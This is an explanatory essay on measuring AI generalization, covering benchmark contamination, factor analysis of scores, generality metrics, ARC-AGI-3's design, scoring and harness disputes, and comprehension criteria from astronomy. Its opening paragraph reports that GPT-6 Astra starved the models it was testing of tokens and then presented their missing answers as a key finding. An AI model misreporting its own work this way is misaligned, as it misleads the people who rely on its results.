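Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, list training to the benchmark as one reason AI's scores have outrun its economic effects. They tested models on the everyday work of Epoch AI, the research institute where they work. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met 65% of the requirements a human employee would have to meet. The models did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks that call for judgment. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about those models.

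Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that even the two models that scored highest on Epoch's combined benchmark index fell short of the employee standard. This could be because developers train models mostly on work that a program can check, or because judgment is simply harder to learn. The results don't separate these explanations.

### Can a system reuse a rule it has worked out?

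Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, looked for shallow skill within ARC. An ordinary ARC puzzle asks only for an output grid. They also asked models to use the same rule in five other ways:

- write a program that carries it out
- decide which of five new pairs of grids follow it
- make up a new pair that follows it
- repair a pair that breaks it
- work backwards from an output grid to a possible input.

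Five models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, produced the right output grid for 63% to 89% of 400 public ARC puzzles, but passed all five of the other tests on only 21% to 58%. On 50 newly written puzzles, they passed all five on 1% to 8%.

These drops are partly arithmetic. A model with an independent 85% chance of passing each test would pass all five only 44% of the time. Beger and colleagues checked for this with 20 puzzles on which GPT-5.4 had already passed every test. It failed at least once in 25.5% of trials when given the five different tests once each, and in 20.2% when given a single test five times. Repeating one test would therefore have caught most of these failures, though testing different uses of a rule does reveal some more. GPT-5.4's results also vary between runs. It passed all five tests on 185 public puzzles in one run and 188 in another, but only 146 were the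 same puzzles.

Beger and colleagues also report that models often contradict rules they have written down correctly. On the public puzzles, when a model's program was right and another of its answers was wrong, the two agreed only 21.1% of the time. That low rate mostly results from selecting such cases, because a wrong answer can hardly ever agree with a correct program. The models also answered each question in a fresh session, without seeing the program.

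The study lacks a proper human comparison. Two or three members of the team tried each new puzzle and kept it if at least one of them produced the right grid. Nobody measured how often people pass all five tests, and many people who can see a rule couldn't program it. The low scores show that these models, mostly run at low reasoning effort, did not reliably grasp new rules. People would probably do better, but we don't know by how much.

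The change in ranking may be the more useful result. MiniMax M2.5 beat Kimi K2.5 on ordinary output grids, 72.9% to 63.4%, but Kimi passed all five other tests on 38.6% of the puzzles and MiniMax on 20.6%. An evaluator who relied on the ordinary score would have chosen the model worse at using the rules.

Other researchers change the surface details of a familiar problem but keep the method of solving it the same. GSM-Symbolic, by Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues, turned school arithmetic questions into templates with changeable names and numbers. Models from 2024 often did worse on the new versions. They did much worse when a question included an irrelevant detail, such as five of the kiwis somebody had picked being smaller than average. Someone who understood the arithmetic would ignore the size of the kiwis. This was good evidence about those models but is a poor guide to the leading models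 of late 2026, which are much better at mathematics.

### One dimension behind many benchmarks

Models that score well on one benchmark tend to score well on most others. If practice produced only separate skills, a model's coding score might reveal little about its biology score. Epoch AI measured how similarly pairs of benchmarks rank models, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The median correlation was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* finds that a single number per model approximates its scores on 39 benchmarks well.

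*Factor analysis* is a statistical method that looks for a few hidden quantities, called factors, that could account for such correlations. In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023), Ilić and Gignac found that one general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variation in 12 tests. A test's *loading* is the strength of its link to a factor, and the square of the loading is the share of the differences between models on that test that the factor accounts for. Mathematics had a loading of 0.96, so the general factor accounted for about 92% of the differences in mathematics scores. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) finds one factor that accounts for 75% of the variation in 156 models' scores on ten benchmarks.

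Other studies have had less clear-cut results. Burnell and colleagues, in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), found three factors, which they interpreted as comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. Krakauer, in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), found that the correlations among 14 benchmarks were all positive, but the correlation between HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, and MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam, was only 0.04.

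*ADELE technical blog* connects such conflicts to tests that aren't varied enough. Psychologists needed decades to assemble tests that cover most of human intelligence, and AI may need a different set. The blog is part of a project in which Hernández-Orallo and colleagues use *general scales* instead of factors. They rate each question on 18 kinds of demand, such as attention or specialist knowledge, and measure how a model's success falls as each demand rises. Adding or removing models from the sample can change a factor but not a question's demands, so the scales are a better basis for comparing systems across studies.

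Even with a strong general factor, models can differ widely on particular tests. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall on Epoch's index, with 170 for mathematics and 164 for software engineering, where Fable 5.1 scored higher at 167. The contrast is much larger in Anthropic's figures, where GPT-6 Astra beat Fable 5.1 at reading charts by 71.0% to 44.8% but lost to it on Humanity's Last Exam by 57.2% to 65.6%.

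### Why the correlations don't settle the cause

Imagine three companies that train every skill separately, so that practice in one field never helps in another. These scores are invented.

| Training budget | Law | Coding | Biology | A field nobody trained for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 21 | 19 | 20 | 0 |
| Medium | 40 | 42 | 41 | 0 |
| Large | 62 | 60 | 63 | 0 |

The three trained fields correlate almost perfectly, and a factor analysis would find one strong general factor. That factor would be money.

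Psychologists had a similar argument a century ago about g, the common factor in people's test scores, which Charles Spearman took to be a general ability. In 1916 Godfrey Thomson used dice to simulate test scores, with each test drawing on a random selection of many small, independent causes. The simulation included no general ability, but the scores still showed the pattern that Spearman had taken as evidence for one.

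For language models, size is one obvious common cause. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), the largest factor in Burnell and colleagues' study correlated at 0.70 with the logarithm of a model's parameter count. Larger models might have more general capability, or just room for more separate skills. The tests also overlap. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* treats its 75% factor both as strong evidence of a general capability and as a sign that many benchmarks measure the same thing.

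In the latest scores, Fable 5.2 improved on Fable 5.1 on every benchmark that Anthropic lists for both, from Humanity's Last Exam to a robotics simulation, where the score rose from 27.6% to 64.9%. Either a gain in general capability or training for each of these benchmarks could explain the improvement.

Separately, random error makes close rankings unreliable. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) studied more than 4,000 models and found substantial noise in leaderboard scores. On the Remote Labor Index, Claude Opus 5.5 leads GPT-6 Astra by 21.3% to 20.8%, a difference of about one project.

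### Training in one field and testing in others

Researchers can test whether skills help one another by training a model in one field and measuring how its performance changes in others. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025), Maggie Huan and colleagues trained the same model on mathematics in two ways. It also improved in other subjects when trained with reinforcement learning, but often got worse outside mathematics when trained to imitate worked solutions. This is direct evidence that practice in one field can help in others, and that the training method matters as well as the subject.

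Other evidence is mixed. DeepMind's compression experiment showed transfer from text to images and speech, but Spiesberger and colleagues' gains from near-copies of test questions mostly didn't carry over to related benchmarks.

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that its new models solved two open problems in the physics of black holes. Because the problems were open, the models can't have memorised the solutions. This is strong evidence that they do more than recall stored answers, though physicists have written a great deal about black holes and a model can learn their methods from that writing.

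Current models probably have more than a collection of separate skills. Transfer does occur, but it is uneven, and none of these results shows transfer to a field entirely missing from the training data.

### Generality as a pattern of success

Two systems can solve the same number of tasks but differ in how their successes are spread across difficulty levels. In 2021 Hernández-Orallo and colleagues proposed measuring this spread separately from how much a system can do. They arrange tasks by difficulty and plot the share that the system solves at each level. The area under this curve is the system's *capability*. Its *generality* is high if it solves nearly everything up to some difficulty and little beyond that, and low if its successes are scattered.

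In symbols, h is the difficulty and ψ(h) is the share of tasks solved at that difficulty. Then

capability = ∫ ψ(h) dh

spread² = 2 ∫ h · ψ(h) dh − capability²

generality = 1 / spread

Suppose a benchmark has the same number of tasks at every difficulty level from 0 to 10. System A solves all of the easier half and none of the harder half. System B solves half of the tasks at every level. System C solves 90% of the easier half and 10% of the harder half.

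| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Capability | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Spread | 0 | 5 | 2.2 |
| Generality | no upper limit | 0.2 | 0.45 |

B might be a specialist that has mastered half of the subjects and knows nothing about the rest. An ordinary average doesn't show this, but the generality metric ranks B last. A's failures are also much easier to predict, which helps anyone deciding what to trust it with.

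The metric depends on the scale of difficulty. Defining hard tasks as those most people fail brings back the human frame of reference. If hard tasks are instead those most AI systems fail, a typical system will look general almost automatically, because the hard tasks will be the ones that systems like it can't do. The metric also doesn't detect trained skill, since a lookup table with answers to the whole easier half would score as well as system A.

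Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, argue that evaluators should measure generality rather than intelligence. Measuring intelligence, they say, means assuming that a hidden property explains success across tasks and that a fixed set of tasks can reveal it. They think evaluators need neither assumption. As evidence, they point out that a model with a higher ARC score doesn't necessarily do better on LMArena, where people vote for the better of two answers. This is a weak objection to ARC, because those votes depend partly on style, which ARC isn't meant to measure.

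Their formula for spread also differs from the 2021 one, and it gives strange results. They use

spread² = ∫ (h − h̄)² · ψ(h) dh

where h̄ is the average difficulty of the tasks that the system solves. In the example, A would have a spread of 3.2 and B of 6.5. A system that solved every task would have a spread of 9.1, so it would count as less general than either of them. With the 2021 formula, its spread is zero.

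Extrapolation is the larger difficulty. Dhar and colleagues show mathematically that testing a system on several tasks gives a stronger guarantee about its performance on unseen ones, but only if the unseen tasks come from the same distribution as the tested ones. Nobody in 1600 had a set of tasks that represented microbiology. To expect a system to succeed in a field that its tests don't represent, an evaluator has to believe that something about the system will carry over, whether or not they call it intelligence.

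### When usefulness is all that matters

Work benchmarks were not designed to measure intelligence. The Remote Labor Index, for example, is meant to track automation, and a trained skill can automate a job as well as general capability can. A client who needs a floor plan doesn't care whether the system learned to draw floor plans in a purpose-built environment or worked it out on the spot.

Someone still has to choose which work a benchmark covers. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) think GDPval was wrong to choose fields by their share of the economy. For their own benchmark, they chose fields where they expect the best models to have the most impact, such as chip design and biology, and deliberately left out government and real estate. That is reasonable for tracking frontier models, but the scope still depends on what people already want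 done.

Mazeika and colleagues argue that an AI that automated all current remote work "without overfitting" would probably have many of the same general skills as people, and could take over new jobs as they appeared. Electronic calculators, by contrast, replaced people who did calculations for a living but couldn't do the jobs those people took next.

This is plausible, but most of the argument depends on the condition "without overfitting", which a score on the index can't establish. The index also leaves out physical work, teamwork, projects that involve talking to the client, and work whose results take time to appear. Scientists opening up a new field usually have to do most of these things.

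### Checks an evaluator can run

A model trained specifically for bookkeeping would probably handle altered bookkeeping tasks but fail in an unfamiliar trade, where a general learner might start badly but improve quickly. An evaluator can look for this difference with four checks, using the same harness and budget throughout.

1. *Alter the items.* The evaluator changes names, numbers and irrelevant details, then asks for a different use of the same rule, as PotARCin does. The original items need repeated runs too, because an unreliable model will fail some altered items by chance. Numbers matter here. With 240 items and a score of about 41%, sampling error alone is roughly 6 percentage points either way. People should try both versions, in case the changes made the task harder for everyone. If the model's score drops by much more than theirs, it probably learned something specific to the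 original items. If it doesn't drop, the model may still have practised that type of item.

2. *Move to a new domain.* The best choice is one for which developers are unlikely to have built a practice environment. A low score there could mean that the domain is hard, so the evaluator also needs results from capable people who are new to it and have the same materials. It also helps to compare two models that tie on familiar benchmarks. If one does far better in several new domains, the familiar scores were hiding a real difference.

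3. *Plot a learning curve.* The evaluator gives feedback after each task and records the score as the system gains experience. Suppose one system starts at 70% and ends at 74%, while another starts at 10% and also ends at 74%. The final scores tie, but the first system brought nearly all of its skill with it and the second acquired its skill during the test. The second result is much better evidence that a system can learn something new. The first system may be just as good a learner, but this test gave it little chance to show it, so the evaluator should try it on something less familiar.

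4. *Test transfer between domains.* With access to a model's training, the evaluator can train one copy in a single field and give another copy the same amount of practice on unrelated material, then compare them in several other fields. Outsiders can rarely retrain the leading models, but they can run a weaker version. One copy works through problems in field X and keeps its notes, and both it and a fresh copy then start learning field Y. If the first copy needs fewer examples to reach the same score, something it learned in X helped. A third copy, with notes from an unrelated field, would show whether the help came from X itself or from general advice about taking tests.

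## Building tasks that neither the system nor its developers have seen

A test in a new domain only works if developers couldn't have prepared their system for it, and they can read about any test that has been published. Chollet has worked on this problem since 2019, more recently through the ARC Prize Foundation, which he started with Mike Knoop. There are now three versions of ARC. AI systems did badly on each one at first and much better later, either because they got better at handling unfamiliar tasks or because they and their developers had already seen tasks like these.

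### How the first two versions wore out

Chollet gave ARC-AGI-1, the original collection of coloured-grid puzzles, two protections. Every puzzle has its own rule, so remembering the answer to one doesn't solve another. Each puzzle also comes with too few examples for a program that needs a lot of data. These protections held up fairly well for five years. In 2020 the best of 913 teams solved about 20% of the private puzzles with a brute-force search through combinations of hand-written operations. In 2024 the best entry reached 53.5% with *test-time training*, which uses the examples in the puzzles to adjust a model's parameters during the test.

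ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025, with the same format but rules that take more steps to work out. People need about five minutes to solve an average puzzle, compared with about 30 seconds in the first version. According to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), Yi-Chia Chen won the 2026 competition, whose results came out on December 4, by solving 91.25% of the private puzzles, up from the previous year's 24%.

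By then the foundation had decided that the format was becoming less useful as a test, partly because Gemini 3 had used ARC's colour code unprompted. *ARC-AGI-3* explains how training can undermine a test even when its puzzles are secret. A developer asks a model to invent puzzles like the public ones and solve them, uses a program to discard the wrong solutions, trains the model on the reasoning behind the right ones, and repeats. After millions of puzzles, the model will probably have practised something similar to a private puzzle, even though nobody leaked it.

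The foundation believes this happened with both versions, "either incidentally or intentionally". The colour evidence suggests exposure to ARC data, which a model could get from the public puzzles and the web pages that discuss them, but it doesn't show that anyone ran such a loop. Still, unless evaluators can rule the loop out, they can't tell how much of a high score came from practice.

Developers can also write their knowledge of a format directly into a program. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026) describes AlexNot, a program with no neural network that scored 13.33% on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles at a cost of less than a hundredth of a cent each. It searches for short programs that reproduce the examples, guided by pattern-matchers based on Core Knowledge. The score is impressive for so little computing, but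 as with Evans's ANALOGY, the designers knew what sort of pattern to expect.

### Making ARC-AGI-3

The foundation launched ARC-AGI-3, which uses short video games instead of puzzles, in March 2026. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours, and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing moves until the player acts, so quick reflexes don't help. In one game, the player must get through a kind of maze with guards and moving patrols.

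Nobody tells the player what the keys do or what counts as winning. The player has to find out by experiment, which the earlier puzzles never required. The foundation wants to test exploration, modelling, goal-setting and planning, and it set up its own game studio to build games for this purpose.

The games rely only on Core Knowledge, such as the ideas that objects persist, that things fall and bounce, and that some objects pursue goals. They contain no letters, numbers, pictures of real things or conventions such as green meaning "go". The foundation keeps the games' descriptive names private, since a name could give away the goal, and publishes four-character codes instead.

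To check that two games differ enough, the designers compare the programs that solve them. If the solution to one game takes 400 lines of code and the solution to another takes 300, but a single program of 350 lines or fewer can solve both, the games probably have too much in common. This practical test is related to algorithmic complexity and has the same weakness, because the designers can't rule out a shorter joint solution. It also makes sense only for solutions written for particular games, since a compact general learner would solve both games in any pair and make every pair fail. The designers mostly had to rely on their own judgment to decide whether a game was novel compared with existing video games.

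Random play should not win either. In one check, a program that acts at random plays for a million steps and must not beat any level after the first. The foundation's general limit is one win in 10,000 attempts. A level with five keys that a player can win only by one sequence of six key presses would just pass, because a random sequence of six would be right 1 time in 15,625. The foundation lets the opening level of each game be easier because it serves as a tutorial, and random play wins one of these levels 1 time in 355.

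The foundation then tested 414 candidate games on 486 members of the public. Ten people played each game, with a soft limit of 20 minutes. A game qualified only if at least two of them finished every level the first time they saw it. The foundation's claim that humans can solve 100% of the games means that each game has some people who can solve it, though a typical person may well fail several.

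The final ARC-AGI-3 collection has 135 games. The foundation published 25 as a demonstration, uses 55 to test commercial models over the internet, and keeps 55 for its competition. It chose private games that differ in kind from the public ones, which are easier and leave out many of the private games' mechanics. ARC-AGI-3 has more than four private games for every public one, whereas ARC-AGI-2 had about ten public puzzles for every private one, so a developer could learn a lot about its private set from the public set.

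### Scoring by the number of actions

A player who understands a game needs few moves, while one who doesn't has to try many. The foundation therefore measures *action efficiency*, the number of actions a system needs compared with people. Thinking costs nothing. The score for one level is

S = min(1.15, h / a)²

where a is the number of actions the AI took and h is the human baseline. To get h, the foundation ranks the people who finished the level by how many actions they used and takes roughly the middle one, such as the third-best of five.

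Suppose h is 20 for level 4 of a game, and an AI takes 32 actions. The ratio is 20/32, or 0.625, and squaring it gives 0.39. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, level 1 is worth 1/15 of the total, level 2 2/15, and so on, so level 4 is worth 4/15, or 26.7 points out of 100. The AI earns 0.39 of that, or 10.4 points. Without the squaring, it would have earned 16.7.

The score for a whole game is

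E = min(Σ wₗ over finished levels / Σ wₗ, Σ wₗSₗ / Σ wₗ)

where wₗ is the weight of level l, and an unfinished level has S = 0. The first term stops a system from making up for unfinished levels by playing the others very efficiently. The benchmark score is the average over all the games.

The 1.15 in the formula limits how much a system can gain from a lucky shortcut. According to the foundation's explanation, no level can score more than 115%, but the printed formula applies the limit before squaring, which allows 132%. If a system far outplays people on the first four levels and then needs twice as many actions as they do on the fifth, it scores 85% by the explanation and 96.5% by the formula. Anyone who wants to reproduce a score should therefore check the software.

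To save money, the foundation also stops a model that has used five times the baseline number of actions on a level. It considers the effect on scores negligible, because a level finished that slowly would earn at most 4% of its value. But the levels come in order, so a stopped model apparently loses the later ones too. A system that needed six times the baseline to understand level 2, but could then play as efficiently as people, would lose the last three levels of a five-level game, which are worth 80% of the score. An evaluator interested in unfamiliar domains would want to detect such a system.

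### From under 1% to 100% in nine months

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was the best model at launch, scoring 0.50%. The later GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 scored 0.43% and 0.18%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reviews 160 recordings of their play and reasoning. Sometimes a model abandoned a correct idea or got stuck on a wrong one. In one common failure, it correctly identified what an action did but misunderstood the game as a whole.

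The next results were much better.

| 2026 | Model | Harness | Games | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | Foundation's | Semi-private | 0.50% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Foundation's | Semi-private | 7.8% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Foundation's | Public | 13.3% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's | Public | 38.3% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Foundation's | Semi-private | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's | Semi-private | 99.9% |

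The 55 semi-private games are for testing commercial models. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, with OpenAI's harness, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The foundation had expected people to keep using fewer actions than AI even after AI learned to finish the games. It now thinks that leading models generally play about as efficiently as people once they understand a game.

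The human baseline is demanding because it leaves out everyone who gave up on a level, so Astra beat the middle performer among the people who succeeded. But it is also lenient, because people had no notepad and little reason to be careful. The foundation paid them a bonus for finishing a game, however many moves they took. Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $342 a game, while the foundation paid people about $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses.

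In the December results, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with OpenAI's harness and 70.3% with the foundation's. Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon had a similar gap, 97.5% and 49.8%. Faisal reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the best score with the foundation's harness, 81.2%.

Entrants in the competition on the private games had to use open models on limited hardware, without internet access. Tufa Labs won with a score of 72.56%. Nobody claimed the $700,000 grand prize, which requires a score of 100%, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Competition*.

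*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another high-scoring entry, which reached 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard in nine hours on a single graphics card. The system tests guesses about a game with short sequences of actions, then records which ones it has confirmed and which it has ruled out. Its training did not include the test games, so it had to work out each game's rules during play. But Frieder designed the system for this competition, and one of the selected versions also used reinforcement learning. The score is good evidence that a modest system can learn new games of this kind, but not of developer-aware generalization.

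### The dispute over harnesses

At first, the foundation allowed no tools and gave every model the same short prompt, which told it that it was playing a game and should win. The foundation wanted to measure the model's intelligence rather than that of whoever wrote the software around it.

It had evidence for this concern. Researchers at Duke University built a harness after seeing three of the games. The harness raised Opus 4.6's score from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of a different game, but on another game the model scored 0.0% both with and without it. These results show that the model could read the grids and play well with the right help, but that help designed for some games may be useless in others.

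OpenAI thought the policy made its model look worse than it was. By July, GPT-5.6 Sol had proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem in mathematics, yet it was failing at simple puzzle games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) blames the way the foundation's harness handled memory. 凤凰网's *OpenAI两项改进让GPT-5.6 Sol在AI基准ARC-AGI-3上提分188%* (2026), a Chinese news report on OpenAI's findings, describes two problems:

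- The harness threw away the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could see its earlier actions and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again before each move.
- Once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, the harness deleted the oldest messages. Written out at one character per cell, a single grid takes 4,096 characters, so at most 42 grids would fit. One of the longer levels takes about 50 actions.

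OpenAI turned on two settings available to any customer. One keeps the model's reasoning from move to move. The other, called *compaction*, condenses a long conversation so the model doesn't lose the early part. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote a sixth as much text. In one game where no leading model had got past the first level, Sol finished all six levels.

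Chollet replied that harnesses designed for the benchmark are not allowed, but general-purpose settings are. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* takes this as a concession that the foundation's score had disadvantaged OpenAI. The foundation now publishes both kinds of result.

Chollet's distinction seems right, and the provider's harness is fairer for comparing models with people. A person who plays one of these games remembers what they were thinking a minute ago. The foundation's harness treats the model more like a person with amnesia who has to rely on notes. That is legitimate to test, and the harness puts all companies' models under the same conditions, but it is a poor way to find out whether a model can understand a game.

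Scores obtained with different harnesses are not directly comparable. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many news stories, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. With the same harness as Sol, Astra scored 62.7%.

Harnesses that give a model a method for investigating are harder to classify. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) had models write each game's rules as a program, check the program against everything that had happened so far, and use it to plan. This approach scored 99% with two Claude models and 95% with Sol. Retrodict, a harness on ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, requires a model to show that its proposed rules fit the recorded history before it takes any more actions. It scored 99.9% for $654.

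The advice in these harnesses is basically scientific method, which should help in many domains. But people supplied it, so the score measures what the model can do once somebody has told it how to work. There is also reason for some caution about all three scores, because they come from the public games, which the harness builders could study. Zeng and colleagues reran any game that scored below 80% with a stronger model or setting and kept the better score, which raises the average even if second attempts are typically no better than first ones.

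In one set of runs, the foundation gave Astra a place to write and run code, and the model built its own tools. For the maze game, it first wrote a program to find routes, then added programs to handle combat, predict the patrols, and check its predictions against what happened. An evaluator should give this more weight than success with a harness that prescribes each step, although the people who built the setup had still decided that code would be useful.

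### Memory, practice or adaptation

Better memory clearly explains part of the rise. Astra's best score rose 37 points when OpenAI's harness managed its memory, with the same model and games. But that harness can't explain the rise from 7.8% to 62.7%, because Sol and Astra both used the foundation's harness for those scores.

Astra may simply have taken better notes. It invented a compact notation for objects, positions and plans, with entries such as "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west". Such notes help a system remember, but it has to know what matters in a game before it can write them, so they are also a sign that Astra had a working model of the game.

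Even with its reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% with OpenAI's harness, compared with 35.2% with the foundation's. Those runs presumably had little private reasoning to preserve, so most of the benefit probably came from keeping a better record of the game.

Practice on similar games is much harder to rule out. The foundation released the first preview games in July 2025, over a year before Astra's result, and its software for running games is public and fast. A developer could have used it to train a model on thousands of games it made itself. The scores don't show whether OpenAI did this, and other companies' high scores don't help answer the question because those companies could have done it too.

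But practice can't have taught a system the rules of the private games. Random play almost never wins a level after the first, and a system that had to try everything would use far more actions than people do. A system that uses half as many actions as people must have worked out most of the rules as it played. Practice could have taught it what sorts of rules to expect and how to test for them, much as an experienced gamer picks up a new game faster than a beginner.

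So the rise is good evidence that the leading models can now adapt to new rules within this kind of game, given a decent memory. This is more than the local generalization of a model that has practised bookkeeping. The rise is weaker evidence about domains with no grid, no levels and no guarantee that anyone can win. The foundation calls Astra's result meaningful progress towards generalization but not AGI, because the games, unlike much of the real world, have fixed rules and definite goals. Winning a game also doesn't show that a system could use the game's rules in other ways, as PotARCin required with the older puzzles.

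An evaluator could better estimate how much practice matters by presenting the same rules in a different form, such as a text adventure or a set of sliders and dials, and comparing the model with people who have never seen either form. If the model's efficiency falls much further than theirs in the new form, it has probably learned more about grids than about working out rules in general.

### Does building for a test spoil it?

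Callum Hackett, a critic of this kind of testing, argues that developers need to know a test to build a system for it, and that this knowledge spoils the test. ANALOGY fits the argument well, since Evans could write it only because he knew what the puzzles were like. If the argument holds in general, nobody can set out to pass a test of developer-aware generalization, because preparing for it would disqualify them.

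The foundation responds by keeping the private games secret and making them different from the public ones. Developers know that a private game will have a grid, a few keys and an unstated goal, but they don't know its rules, so they can't build the rules into the system. They can only build a system that learns rules, which is what the test is supposed to reward. Hackett's argument therefore goes too far if it covers every kind of knowledge.

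But his argument does hold against the format. Developers know about the grid, the keys, the levels that build on each other and the limits of Core Knowledge, and they can train for all of them. Keeping the tasks private doesn't prevent this, and developers' preparation improves every month after the format becomes public.

This suggests that the most informative results for any format are the earliest ones, from models whose training ended before anyone described it. The early results for ARC-AGI-3 came from a harness that gave models a poor memory, and the preview games had already been out for eight months. Scores below 1% therefore probably understate what those models could have learned with better memory. For the next format, an evaluator could choose several finished models in advance and test them on the day of publication with their providers' ordinary memory settings. High scores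 would be strong evidence of adaptation, since nobody would have had time to practise, but low scores followed by much higher ones from later models would leave the question open, as they do now.

### A test within human reach

The private games are never very unfamiliar to people, even if they are very unfamiliar to a model. The designers start from assumptions that humans may be born with, and they revise any game that fewer than two in ten people can finish. This standard would exclude nearly all tasks based on microbiology, as well as a game in which objects stop existing when nothing touches them, unless enough people worked out that rule within 20 minutes.

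The foundation has good reasons for these rules. When people solve a game, they prove that it can be solved, and relying on Core Knowledge makes the comparison with machines fairer. The ARC series also aims to measure the remaining gap between AI and human-level AGI, which the foundation defines as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Tasks that humans can't do are irrelevant to that definition.

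Games that people can't solve are relevant to an evaluator who wants to know whether a system could open up a field that people find baffling. ARC-AGI-3 can't test this, and neither can a harder version made under the same rules. Even the scoring formula depends on people, since h, the human action count, has no value for a level that nobody has finished. An evaluator could replace h with a reference program's action count and keep the novelty test, the random-play checks and the private sets. The evaluator would then need evidence other than human success that each game can be learned. The obvious substitute is the designer's knowledge of the rules, which tests of discovering laws in invented worlds rely on.

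The foundation's plans for ARC-AGI-4 have a different focus. In September, ARC Prize wrote that it was looking into how to evaluate "recursive self-improvement" (AI improving AI) and "open-ended innovation". Faisal reports that the new version should appear in the first quarter of 2027 and is aimed at the "invention gap", meaning tasks that require new ideas as well as known ones.

Invention is difficult to grade because the examiner can't write down the right answer in advance. The examiner can instead grade what the invention achieves. If a task asks for a faster sorting method, a computer can time the system's method even if nobody has thought of it before. Such a task could be beyond human ability, but only if the foundation dropped its rule that some ordinary people must succeed. If it keeps that rule and the 20-minute limit, the inventions will have to be fairly small.

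## Deciding what counts as making a domain comprehensible

Evaluators can't observe comprehension directly, in a machine or a person, so they have to look for signs of it, such as accurate predictions or good answers to what-if questions. A system can show some of these signs without the others. Astronomy illustrates this well, because people have had three successful accounts of how the planets move.

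In the second century, Ptolemy had each planet travel round a small circle, the *epicycle*, whose centre travelled round a larger circle around the Earth. In the early 1600s Johannes Kepler replaced the circles with three laws:

- Each planet follows an ellipse, with the Sun at one of its two focal points.
- A line from the Sun to the planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times, so the planet moves faster when it is closer.
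- The square of the time a planet takes to go round is proportional to the cube of its average distance from the Sun.

In 1687 Isaac Newton derived these laws from his laws of motion and a single force, gravity. Any two bodies attract each other with a force proportional to the product of their masses and inversely proportional to the square of the distance between them.

### Prediction and compression

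Prediction is the easiest sign of comprehension to score. Testing it exposes a system that talks fluently about orbits but has no working model of them. Astronomers used Ptolemy's scheme to locate the planets for about 1,400 years, though its predictions for Mars could be off by several degrees.

A system can also predict well by fitting curves. With enough circles on circles, an astronomer can reproduce almost any closed path, so a good fit reveals little about what moves a planet. Neural networks can also predict orbits accurately without having learned Newton's law. It helps to test a model on quantities it was not fitted to. Ptolemy's model of the Moon gave good positions, for example, but it also implied that the Moon should sometimes look almost twice as wide as at other times, which anyone can see is false.

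A compression criterion penalises a system that only stores observations. With Kepler's third law, an astronomer can calculate the length of a planet's year from its distance from the Sun, so the records don't need to include both. Mars is 1.524 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is, and the square root of 1.524³ is 1.88, so its year must last 1.88 Earth years. *Understanding Biology in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) discusses the philosopher Daniel Wilkenfeld's theory that understanding is a form of information compression.

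Compression tests can reward statistical tricks, and their results also depend on how many kinds of phenomena the data cover. For a table of the six planets known in 1687, Newton's theory might compress the data little or no better than Kepler's laws, because it also needs the planets' masses. Its advantage appears once the data include moons, comets and tides. An evaluator looking for a system that could discover a theory like Newton's should therefore ask for one short description of many kinds of data.

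### Explanation

Mars sometimes appears to move backwards across the sky, always when it is opposite the Sun. Ptolemy had to set the speed of Mars's epicycle to make the two coincide. If the planets orbit the Sun, no such adjustment is needed, because Mars appears to move backwards when the Earth overtakes it, which is when the Earth is between Mars and the Sun.

Asking for an explanation identifies a system that has only fitted curves. But a language model can repeat one of the many explanations of orbits in its training data. In an unfamiliar domain it can still invent a plausible explanation, which human graders may like because it is well written. The evaluator should therefore check that the system uses its explanation, by having someone else work out what the stated law predicts in a new case and comparing that with the system's prediction. The models in PotARCin sometimes contradicted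 rules they had written down correctly, so they would have lost marks on this check.
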